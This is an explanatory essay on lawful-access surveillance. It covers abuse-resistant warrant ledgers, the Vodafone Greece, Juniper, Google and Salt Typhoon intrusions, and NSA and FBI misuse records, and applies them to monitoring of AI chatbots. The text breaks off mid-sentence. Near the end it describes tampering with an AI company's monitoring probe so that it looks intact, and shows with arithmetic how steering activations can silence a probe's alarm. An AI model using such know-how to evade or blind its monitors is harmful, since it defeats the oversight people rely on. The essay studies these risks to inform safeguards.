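- What happens to commerce and innovation?
- How much does it cost, and who pays?
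- Does it fit existing law and other government aims?
- How will other countries respond, and how will it affect people there?
- Can somebody evaluate and oversee it continuously?

The committee accepted that access always weakens security somewhat and that lack of access always hampers investigations somewhat, but it couldn't quantify either effect. It also accepted that any access measure can be misused, and concluded that governments should audit access strongly rather than give it up. This is sensible if auditors can detect misuse. With ordinary escrow they often can't, because a thief can copy a key and decrypt recordings elsewhere without leaving a trace.

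### Access that leaves a public record

In 2021, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer tried to fix this in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*. They proposed making decryption mathematically impossible unless the police first publish information about the warrant.

The system's rules are three functions that must be agreed on before it starts. A policy function p(w) determines whether a warrant w is of a permitted kind, a transparency function t(w) determines what the public learns about it, and a scope function determines which messages it covers. After a judge signs a warrant, the police activate it by posting t(w) on a public ledger, which anyone can read and nobody can secretly change, along with a proof that the warrant satisfies p that doesn't reveal the warrant itself.

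In the version for future messages, the sender's software fetches the latest ledger entry and encrypts each message twice. One copy is for the recipient and the other is for the police, who can extract the message if an active warrant covers it and otherwise learn nothing about its content. The software attaches a proof that both copies contain the same text, so that a sender can't give the police a fake. The sender never learns whether a warrant applies.

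This design has no master key, and its ledger holds no secrets. A thief who stole the police's decryption data would get only messages that active warrants already covered. Even if the police and the judge are both corrupt, they can't read a message without posting the required information. This largely answers the 1997 argument about concentrated targets, and shows that at least one form of access can leave other people's messages secure.

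The guarantee holds only if somebody sets the system up honestly, nobody can forge ledger entries, and the underlying cryptographic tools are sound. The general version is very inefficient, and Green and colleagues say they aren't proposing it for real-world use. The system also doesn't stop criminals from encrypting a message with something else before sending it.

Providing access to old messages is much harder, because the sender has to lock a message today so that it opens only if a proper warrant later appears on the ledger. This calls for extractable witness encryption, in which the "key" is a proof that certain conditions hold, and a fully general form of this probably can't exist. Green and colleagues proved that any system meeting their definition for old messages would provide a specialised form of such encryption. They suggest that access to past messages may be "innately susceptible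 to abuse". The forward secrecy argument therefore still holds in a narrower form, for the kind of access police often want most after an attack.

The design also depends on institutions to write the rules and to act when the ledger looks wrong. Kaptchuk, in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, explains that the team wanted mathematics to enforce the rules because the people they worried about have no regard for the law. That enforcement is only as good as the rules. If t(w) reveals only that a warrant exists, the public can count warrants but can't tell a murder inquiry from a search for a journalist's source. If p permits warrants that cover a whole city, the system will enforce them. The design protects well against outside takeover and secret misuse by the holder, but much less well against a government that openly makes bad rules.

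### The British order to Apple

In 2015 Abelson and colleagues noted that the UK was planning a law that would compel even American companies to provide access. Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act the following year, and in January 2025 the British government used it to issue a secret order to Apple. The *Washington Post* reported in February that the order demanded access to encrypted backups from users anywhere in the world. The order covered Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which only the user has the keys.

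Apple withdrew the setting in the UK instead of building a way around it, and challenged the order before a British tribunal. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the government had issued a new order, this time limited to British users.

The dispute supports the prediction about jurisdictions fairly well, since one country sought data about everyone and another objected. It also shows that a government can gain access without anyone building a new hook, because British users without the setting have ordinary backups, which Apple can decrypt and hand over when the law requires it.

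### What carries over to AI models

Most AI services resemble those ordinary backups. A chatbot's provider has to process the conversation in readable form to answer it, so a hook usually breaks no secrecy between user and provider. The argument that escrow creates a route to the text where none existed therefore mostly does not apply to a probe on a company's own servers. It would apply if a law required a model running on the user's own laptop to report conversations to somebody else.

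Deleting conversations is roughly equivalent to forward secrecy. If a provider deletes them immediately, a thief can't steal them later and a court can't obtain them. Keeping them for safety reviews creates both risks, just as keeping old keys does. A monitor that checks each conversation once and stores nothing avoids most of that risk.

The empirical predictions carry over better. Abelson and colleagues said their analysis also covered systems that give the police direct access to readable data, such as a social network's. The risks from insiders, valuable targets and competing governments don't depend on encryption. Complexity probably matters less while one company runs its own monitoring, and more if thousands of agencies can send it requests. Users who want to escape monitoring can run an openly available model on their own machines, much as criminals could avoid Clipper by buying a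 different product.

The best defence is harder to apply to chatbots. Green and colleagues could force the police to publish first because the messages were unreadable until they did. A chatbot provider already has the text, so a rule that its staff must log each search before reading anything would depend on software permissions and the people who administer them.

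## Wiretap and encryption access taken over by outsiders

Phone companies have for decades used software permissions to control who can use wiretapping equipment, and outsiders have sometimes got past them. People arguing about built-in access repeatedly cite the cases of Vodafone Greece, Juniper, Google and Salt Typhoon. These cases are usually described as spies breaking in through access built for the police. If that is what happened, removing the access would have kept them out, but if they were already inside when they found the wiretapping equipment, removing it would only have limited what they could do or take.

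### Vodafone Greece, 2004–05

In 2004 someone began using software meant for the police to tap the phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

Vodafone's network ran on switches, the computers that connect calls, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, which also supplied two wiretapping programs. One ran on the switch and copied a suspect's calls to a line where the police could listen. Staff used the other, a management program, to enter each court order. Both programs kept lists, which an auditor could compare to look for taps without a matching order.

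Vodafone Greece received the copying software in early 2003 as part of a general upgrade, without ordering it or buying the management program. Greece's rules for this kind of interception took effect only in March 2005, so for two years Vodafone had a hook it couldn't lawfully use.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders installed their own program on three switches. The program turned on the copying software and sent the calls to a set of prepaid phones. It kept its list of tapped numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory and altered the commands that technicians would have used to find it. It had about 6,500 lines of code and changed 29 of the switch's roughly 1,760 software modules. Few people could have written it, but some of them lived nearby, because an Athens company had developed software for these switches for 15 years.

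The targets included the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so the number of calls the intruders listened to is unknown.

The taps lasted about seven months and were discovered by accident. On 24 January 2005 the intruders installed an update to their program that stopped some customers' text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson found the tapped numbers in stored copies of the switch's memory, and warned Vodafone on 4 March that someone had installed unauthorised software. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal on 8 March, before the police could trace the prepaid phones. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the removal alerted the intruders. But their timeline shows no calls from the phones after 4 March, which might mean that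 someone had already warned the intruders.

Vodafone then lost much of the remaining evidence. An upgrade wiped the access logs of two servers, and staff destroyed a visitors' book under normal retention rules. The Greek communications privacy regulator fined the company €76 million.

No one has yet proved who did it. The Intercept, in *A Death in Athens* (2015), blamed the NSA and the CIA. Greek investigators had found that someone moved the SIM card from one of the prepaid phones to a phone registered to the US embassy, and in February 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official. A former US intelligence official, unnamed in the article, said that the Greek government had secretly agreed to the taps as security for the Olympics. The official said the NSA turned them off after the games, then turned them back on without telling the Greeks. The dates fit this account fairly well.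 The intruders removed some of their software on 28 September, just after the Paralympics ended, and installed new software within a week. Both agencies declined to comment.

Two years later, in *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights still attributed the taps to "persons unknown" and had no information about the outcome of the criminal investigation. The case concerned the death of Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning. His mother found him hanged the day after the company removed the software. A prosecutor concluded in 2006 that the death was linked to the wiretapping but found no sign of a crime against him. Nobody has established whether he was involved in the wiretapping.

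If the former official is right, Athens is not purely a case of outside takeover. The wiretapping would have begun with the government's permission, though in breach of Greek law, and become an abuse when those given access kept using it after the agreed period. Defenders of the inevitability claim could reasonably reply that this is worse, because even a hook opened for a limited time and a good reason would have stayed open.

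The intruders had to get onto the switches by some other means before they could turn on the wiretapping software. They were skilled enough programmers that they could perhaps have written their own call-copying function, but that would have taken more work and created more chances for a mistake like the one that exposed them.

Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* reports that the security researchers Blaze and Steven Bellovin both took the case as evidence that built-in interception features become inviting targets, and that Bellovin also stressed logging. Buying the management program might not have exposed the intruders, because they kept their numbers off the list that an auditor would have checked. A separate computer that they couldn't alter would have had a better chance of catching them. It could have compared call records and detected that a small group of prepaid phones received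 calls whenever certain politicians were talking.

### Juniper, 2012–15

Juniper Networks made firewalls that companies and governments used to connect their offices over encrypted links. Encryption needs random numbers, and anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2008 Juniper began generating these numbers with Dual EC, an algorithm that the NSA had designed and NIST had made a standard.

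In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that Dual EC could give the NSA access, though nobody has proved that the NSA designed it for that purpose. The generator relies on two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. There is a whole number d for which P = dQ. Calculating d from P and Q is thought to be infeasible, but whoever chooses Q can pick d first and then compute Q from d and P.

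1. The generator has a secret internal state, s. It releases most of x(sQ) as its random output.
2. It then computes its next state, x(sP).
3. A spy who sees the output can recover the point sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part.
4. If the spy also knows d, they can multiply: d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. This gives them the generator's next state, and therefore everything it will produce from then on.

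The number d thus works like the master key in an escrow system. In 2013 a *New York Times* story based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC. Juniper told customers they should be safe, because it had chosen its own Q and passed the output through a second generator before using it.

This was wrong. After Juniper admitted in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in its products, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues investigated independently in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). Their later account, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), explains that a programming error kept the second generator from ever running in the normal configuration. The release that introduced Dual EC also introduced this error, and it lengthened a random value that Juniper's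 devices sent unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. A spy needs to see about 26 bytes for the attack to be practical.

These changes could have been bad luck or deliberate, and the software alone isn't enough to tell which. Juniper refused to explain how it had generated its Q, so nobody outside the company can say whether anyone ever knew the matching d.

In 2012 intruders who had got into Juniper's source code replaced Q with a different value. Anybody who knew the old d lost access, and the intruders presumably gained it. Juniper shipped the altered software to customers, including the US federal government, for more than three years before discovering the change in an internal review. Its first fix was to restore the old Q, and it promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the research.

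Checkoway and colleagues tested the attack by buying one of the devices and installing their own Q. They could then decrypt individual connections from recorded traffic alone. No one has proved whether the intruders did the same to real customers, or to how many. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that a hacking group linked to the Chinese government had made the 2012 change, and that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon wanted it.

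Dual EC made the intruders' break-in to Juniper's source code far more useful to them, though it wasn't how they got in. They only had to change one constant and the expected answer to a matching self-test. The new output looked exactly as random as the old, so no test of a finished device could have revealed the change. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding this kind of access to a product without it would usually take much more invasive changes, which people are more likely to notice.

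That is probably true, but a second change to Juniper's code weakens the argument a little. By April 2013 somebody had also added a secret password that gave full control of a device. The password was crude and needed no existing hook, but Juniper still missed it for more than two and a half years. So intruders with access to source code can plant a lasting back door of their own. Dual EC, by contrast, offered a way to read traffic silently from a distance, without logging in.

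Someone who broke into an AI company could try a similar trick by leaving a monitoring probe in place but changing what it looks for or who receives the alerts, so that staff would still see a monitor running.

### Google, 2009–10

Companies that receive surveillance orders have to keep records of them. Spies can use these records to learn whom the authorities are watching, even if the records contain no conversations.

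In January 2010 Google announced it had detected an attack from China the month before. The intruders had stolen intellectual property, and Google believed they mainly wanted to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. They had got into two accounts but could see only details such as subject lines. The same campaign had targeted at least twenty other large companies. Microsoft said soon afterwards that the attackers had exploited a flaw in its Internet Explorer browser.

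Google didn't mention surveillance orders in its announcement, and the claim that the intruders reached them comes from the press. In 2010 a news report quoted an unnamed source as saying the intruders had apparently got into a system Google used to respond to search warrants. In May 2013 the *Washington Post*, citing current and former US officials, reported that the intruders had reached a database containing years of information about US surveillance targets. If so, China could have learned which of its agents in the US had been discovered. A Microsoft manager had said a month earlier that the attackers were looking for accounts under wiretap orders, but he later called his wording imprecise.

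This is the weakest of the four cases. Google did not confirm the story, and the public accounts don't establish how long the intruders had access to the records or how many orders they saw. The security writer Bruce Schneier claimed in 2010 that the intruders had exploited a back door built for government searches. The other reports better fit an account in which the intruders got in through a browser flaw and then found or went looking for the surveillance records.

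Spies do want such records. *Exploiting Foreign Lawful Intercept (LI) Roundtable* (2015) is a leaked set of top-secret NSA slides about getting into other countries' wiretapping systems, which The Intercept dates to 2012. One slide is about "tap lists". The NSA was developing software to find patterns in the phone numbers that foreign authorities were monitoring, and a database to store what it learned. An AI company's list of accounts flagged as dangerous would presumably interest a spy agency for the same reason, especially if its own hackers were on the list.

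### Salt Typhoon, disclosed in 2024

US law requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers had broken into several carriers and might have had access for months to the systems the carriers used for these wiretaps. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. According to Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026), analysts widely attribute it to the Chinese government and link it to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency.

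US officials have confirmed only part of the *Journal*'s story. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint statement that listed three things the hackers had done:

- They had stolen customers' call records.
- They had compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.
- They had copied certain information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

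The last item confirms that the hackers obtained material connected with surveillance orders. It doesn't establish that they could start wiretaps of their own, or that they used the wiretapping systems to listen to politicians. People with broad access to a phone network have other ways to intercept calls.

Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the breach affected at least nine US phone and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and that the hackers targeted Donald Trump's phone during the 2024 presidential campaign. A White House official estimated in December 2024 that the hackers had directly intercepted the calls or texts of fewer than 100 people, though they had taken records about many more.

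CISA's director said in January 2025 that its staff had first noticed the hackers in government networks, before anyone connected them with the phone companies. That discovery helped investigators find the other intrusions. In August 2025 the US and a dozen allies published a joint advisory that dated the group's wider campaign to at least 2021, so it had probably gone on for about three years before the public heard of it.

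In the same advisory, the governments said the hackers had mostly exploited known flaws in routers and similar equipment. The White House official had earlier described one carrier where a single administrator account controlled more than 100,000 routers. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers also hadn't got in through SS7, an old and insecure protocol that phone networks use to communicate with each other. One said the hackers had used SS7 only for some early reconnaissance.

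In the most recent official inquiry, investigators in the House of Representatives found that three Chinese state-owned companies had kept equipment, data centre space or network connections in the US, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One of their networks appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This may help explain how the hackers moved data, but it doesn't prove that the company knew about it, and it has no direct bearing on the wiretapping systems.

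The official evidence indicates that the hackers got the surveillance material from networks they had already breached. It is still unclear how many of the carriers had such material stolen, and whether the hackers ever controlled a wiretap.

### What the built-in access contributed

| Case | How the intruders got in | What the built-in access gave them | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
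| Vodafone Greece | Unknown, possibly with inside help | A ready-made way to copy calls | Strong, except on who did it |
| Juniper | Through the company's source code | A way to decrypt traffic by changing one value | Strong that it worked, none in public that they used it |
| Google | Probably through a browser flaw | Records of whom the US was watching | Unnamed officials only |
| Salt Typhoon | Mostly through flaws in network equipment | Information connected with surveillance orders | Officials confirmed the copying but gave few details |

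In the four cases, the access made a break-in more rewarding. It gave the intruders a tool in Athens and at Juniper, and apparently something to steal at Google and the US carriers. None of the cases shows intruders getting in through the access itself, so the popular argument that a door for the police is also a door for spies describes them poorly.

This affects which remedies would work. Removing the copying software from the Greek switches would have made the intruders' task harder, and a different random number generator would have made Juniper's customers safer. But Salt Typhoon could still have stolen call records, and probably some calls, even if US carriers had had no wiretapping systems.

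Phone networks also have serious weaknesses unrelated to wiretap law. In November 2026 EPIC, a US privacy group, released a report that CISA had commissioned in 2022 and kept from the public, covering SS7 and a related protocol. According to the report, people anywhere in the world could readily compromise US networks. Gallagher quotes Senator Ron Wyden as saying that earlier publication would have given Congress time to set security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon attacks. If the former officials are right, fixing SS7 alone would not have prevented the attacks, although broader standards for carriers might have.

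### How often takeover happens

The four cases prove that outsiders can take over or exploit this kind of access, which is enough for the weakest reading of the inevitability claim. They provide very little evidence of how likely this is, because they are only the cases that somebody discovered. Hundreds of phone companies exist, most of them in countries that require some form of wiretapping capability, and nobody publishes a list of the systems that have run for twenty years without trouble.

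The missing numbers make a large difference to any estimate. Suppose that k takeovers are known, that each takeover has a chance q of becoming public, and that N systems were in service for T years. The yearly rate of takeover per system is then roughly

k / (q × N × T).

If there were 1,000 systems over 20 years and each takeover had a one-in-two chance of being discovered, the four known cases would imply that outsiders take over 0.04% of systems a year. With 200 systems over the same period and a one-in-twenty chance of discovery, the rate would be 2% a year. (All of these inputs except the four cases are invented.) Over ten years, the chance that outsiders take over a particular system is 0.4% at the first rate and about 18% at the second. The lower risk would be tolerable for many purposes and the higher one probably wouldn't be, but there isn't enough public evidence to distinguish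 between them.

Even the count of four is uncertain. Juniper's generator wasn't a lawful interception system, and the Google story depends on unnamed officials. Athens is the only one of the four cases where outsiders demonstrably used a lawful interception feature to listen to people, and the intruders there may have started out with permission. Salt Typhoon could be nine or more cases if one counts companies instead of campaigns, though officials haven't said how many of the nine lost surveillance material.

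Most takeovers probably never become public. The Athens taps might have continued for years if the intruders had tested their update properly, and Juniper took more than three years to notice a change in its own code. The leaked NSA slides suggest that attempts are routine. They list 14 countries of interest, including Mexico, Pakistan, Russia and China, and about 60 "fingerprints" for recognising traffic from wiretapping products, whose suppliers include Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei. The slides don't show which systems the NSA got into, but an agency this well prepared probably succeeded at least some of the time, and other agencies are probably trying too.

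Companies and governments also have reasons to keep takeovers quiet. Vodafone Greece took its discovery to the prime minister's office instead of going directly to the police or the regulator, and the public didn't learn of it for almost a year. A government may not want to reveal that foreign spies have seen its list of suspects. So the true number of takeovers is very likely higher than the known number, perhaps many times higher. But this doesn't show that most systems have been taken over, because the number that stayed safe is just as hidden.

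Random inspections could narrow the range. If inspectors chose 300 interception systems at random, examined them thoroughly and found no intruders, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such systems were compromised at the time, since (1 − 0.01)^300 is about 0.05. If they found intruders in 30 of them, the argument for inevitability would look much stronger. The inspectors would have to examine copies of the software on their own machines, because the intruders in Athens had altered the commands used to check the switch.

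## Surveillance access misused by its authorised holders

Misuse by authorised staff is somewhat easier to count than takeovers by outsiders, because some agencies log their employees' searches and have other people check the logs. The best records come from the United States, and they come closer to giving a rate of misuse than the wiretapping cases do.

The records cover three kinds of conduct that deserve different weight. Deliberate abuse is use by someone who knows it isn't allowed, such as an analyst who listens to a girlfriend's calls, and it is always misuse by the holder. Careless use breaks the rules through haste, ignorance or a typing error, though a typing error is hardly misuse. Official widening happens when a legislature, court or agency changes the rules to allow a previously forbidden use. That use no longer counts as a breach, but the people under surveillance are no better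 off.

### Twelve cases at the NSA

In August 2013, soon after the Snowden leaks, Senator Charles Grassley asked about intentional misuse of the NSA's surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied with a list of 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003.

At least seven of the cases in the letter involved a current or former partner. One woman found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and had the system collect calls on that number, which captured her husband's conversations. A man posted abroad targeted nine phone numbers belonging to foreign women over about five years and listened to their calls. A member of the military searched a country's phone numbers to help him or her learn the language. Nothing in the letter suggests a political motive in any of the cases.

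Five cases came to light because the person admitted the misuse or took a polygraph test, and audits or log reviews found four. Another surfaced after a woman told a colleague she suspected her lover was listening to her calls. The NSA's compliance office reported one more, and the letter doesn't describe how the last one was discovered. Audits could catch misuse quickly. A reviewer caught one man four days after he looked up an ex-girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access. But an employee who viewed his girlfriend's call records in 2004 went undiscovered until 2011, when he mentioned it before a polygraph test.

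The NSA's director told senators that the total came to "essentially, one per year", according to *NSA employee spied on nine women without detection, internal file shows*, a news article copied on News Sniffer. The article adds that many more cases might have gone unnoticed. The five confessions allow a rough estimate of how many. If audits missed M cases and a share c of the people responsible later confessed, M is about 5/c. If half confessed, audits missed ten cases, of which five remain unknown. If one in twenty confessed, audits missed a hundred, of which 95 remain unknown. Some NSA staff face repeat polygraphs, so c probably isn't tiny, but nobody knows what it is. The letter also doesn't give the number of searches or of staff with access, so we can't calculate a rate even for the known cases.

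The penalties were mild. Seven of the twelve resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them, and the letter reports no prosecutions.

### The Telecom Italia affair

Most of the NSA cases involved people acting alone for private reasons. At Telecom Italia, Italy's former state telephone monopoly, deliberate abuse was organised as a business. In September 2006 police arrested Giuliano Tavaroli, the company's former head of security, and Emanuele Cipriani, a private detective. Prosecutors in Milan accused them and others of running an illegal trade in files on thousands of people, including politicians, businesspeople, journalists and footballers. Company staff supplied phone records, and corrupt officials supplied information from state databases. Tavaroli later accepted a plea bargain.

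One of the company's internal systems, called Radar, existed to detect fraud. It let staff look up who had called whom without leaving a trace of the search, so it was an oversight hook that nobody was overseeing. (People sometimes describe the affair as mass wiretapping, but it seems to have been mainly about call records and files on people, not the content of calls.)

The trade went on for years before a criminal investigation, rather than a routine audit, exposed it. That isn't surprising, since the department that should have caught the misuse was running it. The case happened where the logs were worst, and unlike the NSA's twelve cases, it involved many victims and people with real influence. It is much closer to what people fear when they say that oversight becomes control.

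### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets the government collect foreigners' calls, emails and messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The targets must be outside the US, but the government also collects their communications with Americans. FBI staff can search the FBI's share of this data for an American's name, phone number or email address.

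The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) explains the legal standard for searches. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to retrieve no more than necessary. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check searches and report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme.

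These lawyers found no significant problems for several years, but from about 2016 they found many. In March 2017, for instance, the FBI ran over 70,000 searches connected with security checks on people who needed access to its buildings, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's practices violated the law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

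The FBI's first reform required staff, from 2019, to give a reason before viewing results about an American, but they could pick one from a drop-down menu. The violations continued. Staff searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and for members of Congress. According to the encyclopedia article, there were more than 278,000 improper searches in total, with a peak between late 2020 and early 2021.

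The lawyers attributed many of the violations to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. Others happened because the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some staff searched it without knowing. Most of these violations therefore count as careless use. But the FBI had chosen that default so that staff wouldn't miss threats, and the court called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient". An institution that keeps misunderstanding a rule in its own favour bears some of the blame, and a donor whose name an analyst searched probably wouldn't care much whether the misuse was careless or deliberate.

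### What happened when the rules tightened

In mid-2021 the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, so staff had to opt in. It also required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and later that year it replaced the menu of reasons with a box where staff had to write their own. More changes followed, and in April 2024 Congress wrote many of them into law and added others.

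| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | Share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | no figure | New internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% | Opt-in, approval for large batches, written reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% | Senior approval for searches on politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | under 1% | Penalties for repeated negligence, approval for all batches |
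| 2024 | 5,518 | under 1% | Approval for nearly every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | no figure | Searches through a filtering tool start to be logged |

The percentages come from reviews whose dates don't exactly match the years in the table, and they cover more than the searches for Americans. The 2023 figure is from the Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate*. The Record, a news site, reported the 2025 count from an FBI letter that contained no explanation for the increase. Most of the 2021 increase came from a single investigation into foreign hackers.

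The FBI's own auditors also found an improvement. They judged that 82% of sampled searches from April 2020 to March 2021 met the standard, compared with 96% of a smaller sample from July 2021 to March 2022. Both samples included data collected under other parts of the surveillance law.

The most detailed figures cover the year after the 2024 law took effect. The Justice Department's lawyers reviewed all 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans, and found that 127 of them, or 1.4%, broke a rule. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the user hadn't narrowed the search properly, and 18 because the user didn't have enough facts. The last 18 are the most worrying, and make up about 0.2% of all the searches reviewed. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies,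 put overall compliance for such searches at 98.9%.

Deliberate abuse is rarer still in these records. The FBI ruled on more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in six. In one of those six, an employee had labelled a search for an American as foreign to avoid writing a reason. It referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct over searches for members of media organisations.

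These audits are probably better at catching sloppy staff than dishonest ones. The lawyers look at whether the facts on record justify the search, so an agent with a plausible cover story could pass. (The NSA's experience points the same way, since confessions exposed more of its deliberate abusers than audits did.)

Several officials worried that the tighter rules were also making staff avoid searches they ought to run, and some employees referred to the penalties as "FISA jail". Nobody has studied whether the FBI missed any threats as a result. A 90% fall in searches in one year could mean that most of the earlier ones were unnecessary, that staff are now too cautious, or both.

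### Searches that nobody logged

Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the decline is not a success story, partly because the FBI changed how it counts. The published number used to be the total number of searches. It now approximates the number of Americans searched for, which is lower, so it is not directly comparable with older figures such as the widely quoted 3.4 million searches for 2021. The change probably doesn't explain the fall in the table, because the inspector general's figures seem to use the newer method throughout.

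The other objection is more serious. The FBI's main search system had a filter that let staff pick a person from a list of everyone in contact with a foreign target and read that person's messages. Nobody had treated this as a search, so the system didn't log it, ask for a reason or require approval. The Justice Department's lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024. The FBI switched it off in early 2025, then restored it with logging. The lawyers thought most of the filtered searches would probably have met the standard, because each one only narrowed a search that staff had already run, but they had no records to check.

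So the true number of searches for Americans in 2024 and the true rate of violations are unknown. The problem may also be wider. The American Prospect (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the judge who renewed the programme on 17 March 2026 objected to tools that agencies had built to process the raw data. According to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, press reports describe a second FBI filter of this kind, apparently used with the Justice Department's approval, and similar tools at the NSA and CIA. The judge's opinion is still secret, and EPIC sued on 24 November 2026 for its release.

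The full audit also misses mislabelled searches, because it covers only those that the FBI labels as being for Americans. In samples totalling about 11,000 searches labelled as foreign, the lawyers found 66 that were really for Americans, or 0.6%. At that rate, if the FBI labelled 100,000 searches as foreign in a year (an invented figure), the full audit would miss about 600 searches for Americans.

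The inspector general relied on the Justice Department's reviews instead of checking individual searches, and considered one year too short to conclude that the problems were over. The FBI's internal audit office has been understaffed since it opened, and its head resigned in April 2025 after the FBI moved to eliminate the position. The low rates depend on people continuing to do these reviews and audits.

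### When the purpose itself widens

Audits compare conduct with the current rules, so they can't detect a change in the rules. The 2024 law that tightened the rules on the FBI's searches also widened the programme's purpose. According to ODNI's annual transparency report (2026), Congress added the international drug trade, including fentanyl-type drugs and cocaine, to the definition of foreign intelligence. The law also lets the government order more kinds of company to help, including many businesses with access to communications equipment.

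In February 2025, the court refused the government's first application to collect information on drugs because the NSA's and CIA's procedures didn't spell out the stricter test that applies to information about Americans. The agencies amended the procedures, and the court approved them in April. Judicial review improved the safeguards but delayed the new purpose by only seven weeks.

The permitted uses of surveillance data can also narrow. The FBI used to be allowed to search the data purely for evidence of ordinary crimes. In 2018 Congress required it to get a court order before viewing the results of some of these searches. By September 2021 the FBI had never applied for one and had violated the requirement several times. The 2024 law banned such searches, with limited exceptions, and the Justice Department's lawyers think the ban has effectively ended the violations.

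Anyone can read a public statute that widens surveillance, but not a secret legal interpretation that does the same. Americans learned about the second filter only because reporters found out what a classified opinion said, and there is no way to estimate how many similar decisions never leaked.

The programme's legal basis is now uncertain. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues under the one-year approval the court gave in March. An expiry date is supposed to force a legislature to reconsider the access, but this one has not stopped the collection.

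### Which reading the figures support

The pessimistic reading is that misuse turns up wherever the records are good enough to show it. The NSA and FBI figures are consistent with this, and the Telecom Italia case suggests that worse misuse goes unseen where records are poor. Even the best results include some errors. MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026) reports that a staff report from the US privacy oversight board found that agencies followed the rules for choosing foreign targets more than 99.8% of the time, across a very large number of decisions.

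On an optimistic reading, misuse is a small share of use and falls when approval and logging get stricter. The figures support this fairly strongly for careless use. The measured failure rate fell by about nine-tenths between 2021 and 2024, and the number of searches fell even faster, so the filter would have to hide very many bad searches to cancel the improvement. Tens of thousands of batch searches were improper between 2019 and 2021, but after every batch needed a lawyer's approval, the Justice Department found only two failures of the standard among them. The drop-down menu, which required almost no effort, achieved little.

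Some errors will probably persist because people will always mistype phone numbers, but that doesn't mean some abuse is also unavoidable.

The figures on deliberate abuse support only a weak form of the pessimistic reading. Such abuse happens, and few cases are known, but the way they surfaced implies that others didn't. No agency has published abuse rates from before and after a reform, which would show whether stricter logging reduces abuse. Neither reading helps much with official widening of the permitted purpose, because approval and logging enforce whatever purpose the law currently allows.

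## Experiments on reading and steering a model's internal states

Unlike a tool for searching people's messages, which can't rewrite them, a probe on an AI model may also help people control what it monitors, because the direction it uses to detect a property also suggests a way to change that property. If these directions always worked for steering, any company that could read its models' activations would also know how to steer them, and only permissions would stop people who monitor a model from controlling it. Researchers have tested this on dozens of behaviours and found that it often works, but less reliably than the math would predict.

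### The arithmetic of probes and steering

Activations usually number in the thousands, and researchers can treat them as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. Some directions in this space correspond to properties people recognise. If there is a direction for friendliness, the activations lie further along it when the text is friendlier.

The simplest kind of probe computes a score h·v from the activations h and the direction v, which has length 1. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. If h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), the score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. A probe that raises an alarm at any score above 2 would raise one here.

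Steering replaces h with h + a·v, where a sets the strength. With a = 2, the activations become (5, 1) and the score rises to 5. With a = −2, they become (1, 1), the score falls to 1 and the alarm stops. In general, because v·v = 1,

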